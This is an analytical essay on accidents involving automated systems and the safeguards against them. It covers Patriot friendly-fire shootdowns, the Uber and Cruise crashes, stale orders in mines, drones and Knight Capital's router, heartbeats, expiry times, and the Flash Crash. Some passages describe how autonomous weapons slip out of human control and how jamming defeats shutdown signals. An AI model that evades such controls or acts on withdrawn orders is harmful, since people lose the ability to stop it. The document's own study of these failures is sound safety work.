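The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio system in which a ground station sends a query and a friendly aircraft returns a code. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home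 in on radars, were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no response. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, but the target was an aircraft, and they killed its pilot and navigator.

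The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though the Tornado's IFF probably could not have responded in any mode if it had no power.

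The lack of a transponder signal was weak evidence in any case, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder sends one. It was also one of the computer's criteria, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the computer's label would have counted the same evidence twice. The crew needed a source that did not depend on the transponder, such as a wider picture of the air traffic around them, but they did not have one. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that a machine fired by itself.

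Investigators agreed on the sequence of events but differed in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in perceived self-defence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the deaths. This is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

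Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C that was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Register (2004) reports that two missiles were fired.

The computer had labelled White's aircraft a ballistic missile. According to Ding, this was probably because nearby Patriot radars were following the same aircraft and their pulses produced false missile trajectories, known as ghost tracks. By the six questions, this is primarily a misidentification and secondarily an interaction effect, because several radars operating together produced the false track. In both fatal cases, a person had a chance to object. In White's case, the operator approved the launch "without independent scrutiny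 of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings.

After the Tornado accident, a senior RAF commander recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With either measure, the crew could have learned that Patriots could not recognize their aircraft, and procedures already existed for returning without IFF.

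The US Army changed its firing rules, and by about 2020 its manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode and typically used the automatic one. Which rule applies depends on how the computer classifies the object, and in 2003 it classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. A jet misclassified in either way today could still fall under the looser rule.

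### The Vincennes and the descending airliner

The Patriot crews correctly read screens that displayed wrong information. The Vincennes crew reported that the Iranian airliner was descending, although their screens correctly showed it climbing.

Nobody has established why the crew thought the climbing airliner was descending. The Navy and Congress favoured "scenario fulfillment", in which a trained crew expecting an attack unconsciously ignores or misreads whatever does not fit. Later examinations put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Besides the mix-up of track numbers, one suggestion is that somebody read the aircraft's range as its altitude. Its range was falling as it approached while its altitude was rising, so this mistake would have made a climb look like a dive. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire,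 several times longer than the crew that shot down the Tornado had, but they still misidentified it.

Better radar would not have helped, because the ship had already recorded the correct altitude. The climb-rate display that Jaffe had argued for might have helped, as might a simple program that compared the crew's spoken reports with the recorded altitude. Such a program would have been useless in the Patriot case, because the crew and the computer agreed.

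### Why most alarms can be false

The Patriot crews also had to pick out a few missiles among many friendly aircraft, which would have been hard even for an excellent classifier. In the first 30 days of the war, Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. These figures come from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, as cited by Brookings.

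Let *m* be the number of real missiles and *n* the number of friendly flights. Let *s* be the share of missiles that the system flags and *f* the share of friendly flights that it flags by mistake. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

P(real | alarm) = *sm* / (*sm* + *fn*)

The invented error rates below show what happens when friendly flights outnumber missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Suppose the system flags 99% of the nine real missiles, which rounds to all nine.

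| Friendly flights flagged by mistake | False alarms | Real missiles flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 8.9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 68% |

A system that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in more than four out of five alarms. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the system would have to misidentify only about one in 4,600 friendly flights.

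The wartime record roughly fits this pattern. By Ding's count, the Patriots' 12 engagements included the three friendly-fire incidents. Three errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 14,000, which would be an excellent test result, but a quarter of the engagements were mistakes. The comparison is loose because many sorties never went near a Patriot, a single sortie could pass several batteries, and the F-16 incident involved a radar lock, not a launch. The other nine engagements were also against ballistic missiles, whereas the Tornado was misidentified as an anti-radiation missile, and these figures don't include the number of anti-radiation missiles.

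Suppose an independent second check, added to the middle row, rejects 90% of false alarms and passes 95% of real ones. The false alarms drop from 41 to about four, and the chance that an alarm is real rises from 18% to 67%. But the second check must fail for different reasons from the first. If both depend on the aircraft's transponder, a jet with a dead transponder fails both, and the second check adds almost nothing.

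Narrowing the criteria lowers *f* directly. The RAF board thought the Patriot's criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. However, narrower criteria also lower *s* if the enemy turns out to have other missiles.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Pedestrians are far more common than missile attacks, and a self-driving car has several seconds and many sensor readings in which to recognize one. The best-documented failure to recognize a pedestrian happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final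 seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
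| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian the whole time, but the software never labelled her as one because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. She might have survived the wrong labels alone, but each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It then predicted the path from the new label, treating an unknown object as stationary and predicting that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Plotting the successive positions without labels would have shown an object moving steadily across the road.

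The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, waited one second before responding. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over, and engineers included it because they feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The fear was reasonable, because needless hard braking would have led to more rear-end collisions. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

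When the second was over, the car still could not avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set. The design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a crash, not merely soften one, so with 0.2 seconds left before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

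A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the lost second mattered less than it seems. Uber limited how quickly the car's deceleration could change to 5 m/s³. Under that limit, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. There was a larger opportunity to avoid the crash when the radar first detected her. The car was then about 350 feet away at 44 mph, and a mild deceleration of 2 m/s² would have stopped it in roughly 320 feet. A car that slowed like this for every unidentified object near the road would be unbearable to ride in, but one that kept each object's motion history would have needed to do it far less often.

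The car also had a second system that might have caught the error, Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo ran the test itself and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling close to the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian detection. Even so, they are good evidence for independent sensing, because Volvo's system did not rely on the labels that Uber's software kept changing.

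Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. It solved the radar conflict and left Volvo's system on. It also kept an object's motion history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block and removed action suppression. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. In a simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

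The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the woman or reduced the force of the impact. Under the six questions, the car's action is still a misidentification. The operator could have seen what the software misidentified, but only if she had been watching the road.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Unlike the car in Tempe, an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did stop on October 2, 2023. Most of the argument since has been about what it did after stopping.

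A pedestrian walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and later fled. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the rest from the Quinn Emanuel report and an attached technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Times are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

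- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would have avoided her entirely.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands.
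- **Impact:** It hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side collision.
- **1.78 seconds after:** It comes to a stop with the woman underneath.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It starts moving again to pull over, and drags her at up to 7.7 mph.
- **5.8 seconds after:** Mismatched wheel speeds, which her legs had caused, put the system into a degraded state, and it begins to stop.
- **8.8 seconds after:** It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on.

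The second movement resulted from two errors. Exponent found that the software had lost track of the woman's position and so wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane rather than stay put. The car was already in that lane, but the digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

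Unlike the error in Tempe, this one concerned the woman's location. The software had identified her only intermittently, but Exponent found that this made no difference after the impact, because the system treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This matters to anyone designing a monitor, because a rule to assume the worst about an object's classification was already in force and did not help.

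Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that a driverless car reaches when something goes wrong, although the standard behind the term does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until it was clear where every vulnerable road user was, including anyone under it, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. By then the car had waited a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over.

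Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the road. Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and the city had complained loudly. A stationary car in a live lane can also cause another crash. But a car that has just hit something unidentified is in a different position from one with a failed sensor, and Cruise's software did not distinguish the two well enough. Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that a car with the new version would have stayed still.

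Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, since people take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, and she landed only 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Koopman objects that the analysis treats the car as a superhuman robot when excusing its acceleration towards a crosswalk, but compares it with an ordinary person when excusing its failure to react. The objection seems fair, given that fast reactions are one of the industry's main selling points. They agree about the dragging. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

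The company then made a similar mistake. At 12:16 a.m. its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues what had actually happened, after finding it in data from the remote assistance centre, where contractors had watched part of the incident as it happened.

### When waiting is worth it

These accidents suggest that the confidence an agent needs before acting should depend on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that its belief is true, *W* the harm from acting on a false belief and *M* the harm from not acting on a true one. Acting does less harm on average than not acting when

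*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

For the Cruise car, *M* was a blocked lane and some added risk of a second crash, and *W* was a person under the wheels. If *W* is 10,000 times worse than *M*, the car needed more than 99.99% confidence that nobody was there, which no system with blind spots beneath it could reach.

In air defence, a wrong shot at a Tornado kills two people, while the missile that a Patriot failed to stop at Dhahran killed 28. With those numbers, the same formula gives a threshold of 2/30, or about 7%, so a crew should fire even on some alarms that are probably false. At the 18% in the middle row of the earlier table, never firing would lead to about five deaths per alarm on average, and firing at once to about 1.6. This is the best argument against stricter checks on air defences, and anyone who proposes them has to answer it. Dhahran is an extreme case, though. If an average missile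 that gets through kills one person, the threshold rises to 67%.

The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting briefly. The RAF board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Suppose that a delay of some seconds would correct 70% of false alarms but let through 10% of the real missiles that an immediate shot would have stopped. With an 18% chance that the alarm is real, and Dhahran's death toll for a missile that gets through, waiting would lead to about one death per alarm on average, fewer than firing at once. If the delay let through more than about 23% of real missiles, firing at once would be better. All of these rates are invented. The real ones depend on the missile's speed and distance, and engineers would have to work them out beforehand because nobody can do it in a minute during an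 alarm.

The value of a delay for human approval also depends on what the person can add. A Patriot operator who sees only the computer's symbol and the missing IFF reply has no evidence to contradict the computer, so asking for approval mostly uses up time. With a link to headquarters, the same operator might have known that a pair of Tornados was due to return. Cruise's remote staff had video and sound that showed a person on the bonnet, but the car did not wait for them.

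Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, recommends "tactical patience", which means letting an uncrewed system move closer for a better look and accepting that the enemy may destroy it. When only a machine is at risk, *M* includes no lives and the threshold for firing rises sharply. The Patriot crew did not have that choice because they thought a missile was heading towards them.

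## Evidence on stale orders: sea mines, loitering weapons and Knight Capital

An agent can identify its target correctly and still do something nobody wants, because the order it is following no longer applies. An order can go stale in four ways:

- Something has already fulfilled it, and the agent carries on.
- The person in charge has withdrawn it, but the message has not reached the agent.
- Nobody has withdrawn it, but circumstances have changed and the person in charge would no longer give it.
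- People have forgotten it, and it survives in old code or an old configuration until something sets it off.

Where to find the information that would reveal the error depends on why the order is stale. There is usually a record when an order has been fulfilled, and a commander who has withdrawn an order knows it. When circumstances change, people may hear the news without connecting it to an agent they sent out hours ago. Nobody is thinking about forgotten code. Language-model agents can also lose an earlier instruction during a long task.

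### Mines that outlast their purpose

A sea mine follows one standing order, to explode when a ship comes close enough, for as long as its mechanism lasts. Governments tried to limit this in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907. It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

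A mechanism inside the weapon can detect each of these conditions without receiving a message, but it can't detect the end of a war. The convention therefore also requires each country to do its utmost to remove its mines when the fighting stops.

The rules had large gaps. Countries without suitable mines only had to convert their stock "as soon as possible", and the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that sense a passing ship.

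The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) requires at least 90% of anti-personnel land mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. A back-up mechanism in each mine must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10,000 mines just meet the standard, 1,000 could remain after 30 days and ten after 120, so the back-up has to disarm 99 of every 100 mines that failed to self-destruct.

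The back-up can be as simple as a battery that runs down. This is a good design because a part wearing out is more dependable than a part working after months in the mud. But the figures are design requirements, so they provide little evidence of how mines perform in the field.

Hand-laid mines do not need these mechanisms if they are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The protocol thus allows supervision instead of a timer, provided that the army either clears the mines before it leaves or hands the area to another force that takes over the duty. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea.

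Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz show how hard it is to withdraw an order from a weapon that cannot receive messages. Iran began laying them in March 2026, during the US and Israeli attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although Iran's deputy foreign minister denied it. *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (The Week, 2026) reports that, according to US officials in April, Iran had not kept systematic track of the mines and some had drifted. Over the summer Iran agreed to remove them, but the agreement collapsed and Iran never did so, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). While the agreement held, the mines were still carrying out an order that Iran had promised to cancel. After it collapsed, Iran may have wanted the mines there again, so the order may no longer have been stale.

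Poor records also made it hard to know how many mines there were. In June the UN's shipping agency estimated about 80 in the usual lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). By late August the US military had swept more than 200 suspicious objects from the main lane, and US officials said in Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026) that only 11 were mines. The two counts may not cover the same waters, and the second comes from one side in the war. Kazianis's *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (2026) reports that the clearance took four and a half months and covered only the two main routes through the strait.

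### Weapons already in the air

A loitering weapon relies on a description of its target and on what its commander knew at launch. It has no information about the later changes that UNIDIR lists among the causes of failure. If friendly troops captured an enemy radar site and left the radar running, a weapon launched an hour earlier would correctly identify the radar, destroy it and kill the troops. Better sensors would make this mistake more likely, because the weapon would find the radar sooner.

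The armed patrol drone that Scharre imagines could do more damage than that. A Harpy cannot return, so launching one amounts to a decision to use force. But a military could send a recoverable drone to patrol a tense border before any fighting. If that drone is armed and can choose its own targets, the military has in effect delegated the decision to start hostilities. Scharre thinks militaries might still prefer such a drone in a crisis because it risks no pilot, reacts quickly and can defend itself if an enemy jams its communications.

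The order would be stale if the commander launched the drone intending it to fire and a truce followed. If the commander never wanted it to fire in a crisis, the instructions were wrong from the start, and a recall signal would be correcting a mistake in how they were written. Scharre's case is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often either would happen.

A weapon that no longer responds to commands causes trouble even if it never fires, because nobody can safely go near it. Scharre credits this point to John Borrie of UNIDIR and calls the result "accidental mining", which could cover a much wider area than a minefield.

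### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

The best-documented stale order comes from the stock market. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs kept filling customer orders that it had already filled, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but they are detailed and mostly concern facts that computer logs would record.

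The program, a router called SMARS, divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router. They did not retest Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop when an order was full.

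In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

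When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. The SEC's press release (SEC, 2013) reports more than 4 million orders sent, while its formal order counts 4 million executions. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

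Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their main risk screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

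People noticed the problem almost at once, so faster detection would not have saved much of the 45 minutes. They spent most of that time working out the cause, though they did not need to know it to disconnect the router.

### What a working limit would have saved

The account where the position built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted purchases and sales added up to a position of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. As a rough estimate, if the position grew evenly, it passed the limit in less than a second. Knight lost $460 million over those 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute.

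The table shows what would have happened if trading had stopped at various times after the position passed the limit, assuming the loss also grew evenly.

| Trading stops | Position | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit, automatically | $2 million | $0.14 million | Nearly $460 million |
| 10 seconds later | $27 million | $1.8 million | $458 million |
| 1 minute later | $150 million | $10 million | $450 million |
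| 5 minutes later | $740 million | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes later | $2.2 billion | $153 million | $307 million |
| 30 minutes later | $4.4 billion | $307 million | $153 million |

The real losses probably did not build up as evenly as the table shows. A large position moves prices against its owner and costs more to unwind, and the attempted repair caused more servers to malfunction partway through. For both reasons, an early stop would probably have saved more than the table shows, although prices just after the opening may have been unusually bad, which would make the saving smaller.

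Even a cap a hundred times higher, at $200 million, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million. A looser cap is useful because a tight one would sometimes halt the router by mistake, and the router handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. The cap would also have to count orders still waiting at exchanges. Knight's existing position limits did not, so those orders could have carried a position past the limits.

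Knight already had the necessary technique. One of its trading groups used an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

### Stale order or malfunction

This can reasonably be called a malfunction because a technician made an installation error, a counting function was broken, and the SEC refers to software malfunctions. The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event.

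Under the six questions, though, the router did carry out the action it selected, which was to send child orders. It had no information that the parent orders were full, so the main type is a stale order, with malfunction as secondary. The case involves two of the four ways an order goes stale, because a forgotten piece of code made the router repeat orders it had already fulfilled.

The two readings lead to different safeguards. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, divides the SEC's findings in much the same way. One group concerns how Knight installed, tested and reviewed its code, and the other concerns checks on the router's output that the SEC's market access rule required and Knight lacked. Better installation would have prevented this particular fault, while an output check would have caught it and any other fault that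 made the router repeat orders, even one nobody had thought of. Knight needed both, but the output check is more useful to a firm that cannot predict its next mistake.

### Safeguards against stale orders

An expiry time is the simplest safeguard. The order lapses at a set moment unless someone reissues it, so the safeguard works even when the agent is out of contact and everyone has forgotten the order. The right time is hard to choose in advance, since an hour may be ample for a drifting mine and far too long for a trading program. Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened and meant them for the opening auction, so a rule that they lapsed a minute after the opening might have held the loss to about $10 million, provided a component other than Power Peg enforced it.

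Renewal of authority suits longer tasks. The agent may continue only if somebody confirms at regular intervals that the order still stands. If the interval is ten minutes, the agent can act on a withdrawn order for ten minutes at most, and for five on average if withdrawals come at random. But a person who supervises 40 agents at that interval has to make a decision every 15 seconds, and will soon approve them all without looking. Software can handle some renewals by checking the order against a schedule or list of ceasefires, provided that people keep these up to date.

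A heartbeat is a short message that the supervisor's system sends at regular intervals to confirm that the agent is still in contact. If too many fail to arrive, the agent goes into a safe state. The Hague rule on drifting mines applied an early version of this idea without radio, requiring a mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceased to control it. Engineers have to decide how many missed signals to tolerate. If the system sends one a second and 5% go missing at random, an agent that halts after a single miss will halt about every 20 seconds. One that waits for five misses in a row will halt by mistake about once in 39 days. Real signals tend to disappear in bursts, for example in a tunnel, so mistaken halts would be more common than that. A heartbeat also shows only that the connection works. It would not have helped at Knight, whose servers were in contact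 with its staff throughout.

Stopping an agent may leave some of its orders active elsewhere. A trading program that loses its connection can no longer cancel its offers, and other traders may accept them at outdated prices. With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders when the connection drops. This would not have stopped Knight's router, which stayed connected, but it lets staff disconnect a system more safely when they do not know what is wrong. A robot needs an equivalent safeguard if copies of its orders are queued for other robots.

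Reconciliation compares what an agent sends out with what people asked it to do. Let *Q* be the number of shares in a customer's order, *F* the number already traded and *O* the number in child orders still waiting at exchanges. The system should allow a new child order for *c* shares only if

*F* + *O* + *c* ≤ *Q*

If a customer wants 1,000 shares, and 900 have been bought and 100 are waiting, the check would block any further child order. The SEC named a comparison of this kind as one of the controls Knight lacked. The check has to keep its own count, because one that relied on Power Peg's count would have failed when that count did. It also blocks only orders that would exceed the customer's total, so if a customer cancels halfway, it will let the rest through unless somebody sends it the cancellation.

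The last safeguard is to remove code, data and permissions that nobody uses. Somebody also has to confirm that the removal worked, because Knight meant to delete Power Peg from all eight servers but its technician deleted it from only seven. An automatic comparison of the servers' software would have found the one that still had it. Leftover data can also do harm. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and based its prices on it on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its list for such exercises, but did not consider what else might be left over in its other systems.

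### If an enemy jams the signal

If a weapon stops when it misses a heartbeat or renewal, anyone with a strong enough transmitter can disable it by jamming the signal, perhaps along with every other weapon of its type. One of the main reasons militaries want autonomy is so that weapons can keep working without contact. Militaries may also cut contact themselves. UNIDIR suggests that a commander planning a surprise attack could value radio silence more than the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

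A drone that loses contact need not stop everything it is doing. Designers could let it finish a strike that a person has already approved and defend itself on the way home, but forbid it to search for new targets. They could also give its orders an expiry time, which a clock inside the weapon can enforce without a signal. A commander who expects two hours of jamming can issue an order that lasts two hours, and accept that nobody may be able to withdraw it in that time.

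These measures reduce the harm from jamming but don't eliminate it. For an air-defence battery under missile attack, a halt could be the worst possible response, and a crew on the spot with authority to fire is a better fallback than a timer. This fallback has risks too, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had such authority and no direct link to headquarters. For a warehouse robot or a trading program, losing contact usually causes some delay and lost business, and stopping is reasonable. A drone patrolling before a war has begun is closer to those cases than to the air-defence battery. If jamming sends it home, the military loses some surveillance, but if it stays and fires on an old order, it could start the war.

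## Market and fleet records of interaction effects

Knight's losses came from its own router, and an engineer could have found the fault by examining that router alone. An interaction effect may involve no faulty part, so investigators need to know what every agent did and in what order.

Financial exchanges record most of this. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used a futures market's log that lists the accounts on both sides of each trade, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. The log let them work out what more than 15,000 accounts had bought and sold at any moment. The SEC analysed data on over 19 billion shares traded on the stock market on the day of the crash, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

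The futures log omits orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them, and it records what each account did but not why. It is also confidential, so few outsiders can check the results.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

One of the simplest loops on record appeared in public prices on Amazon. In 2011 a colleague of the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he watched the prices and worked out the rules that set them.

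Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is growth of about 26.8% a round. From the first price Eisen saw, $1,730,045.91, these rules predict that bordeebook's price would reach $3,536,674 two rounds later. Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

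Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons, but both strategies make sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook may not have owned the book, and would have needed the extra 27% to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. If a competitor had charged a fixed $40, profnath's program would have set its price at $39.93 and bordeebook's at $50.82. Neither price would have changed again, so a test of either program on its own would have found nothing wrong.

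The prices keep rising as long as the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, but lowering the prices does not change the multipliers. If both sellers had kept their rules, the price would have returned to its peak after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

The loop did little harm beyond making two copies of a book unsellable, and one seller could easily have stopped it alone. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, profnath would have settled at $199.66, and bordeebook would not have needed to know that profnath's program existed. A limit on one agent works here because the loop pushed that agent's price far outside any sensible range. In larger markets, each agent can stay within its usual range while the market collapses.

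### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares suddenly fell to nearly 1,000 points below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated together and released their findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

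The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
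| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the drop |

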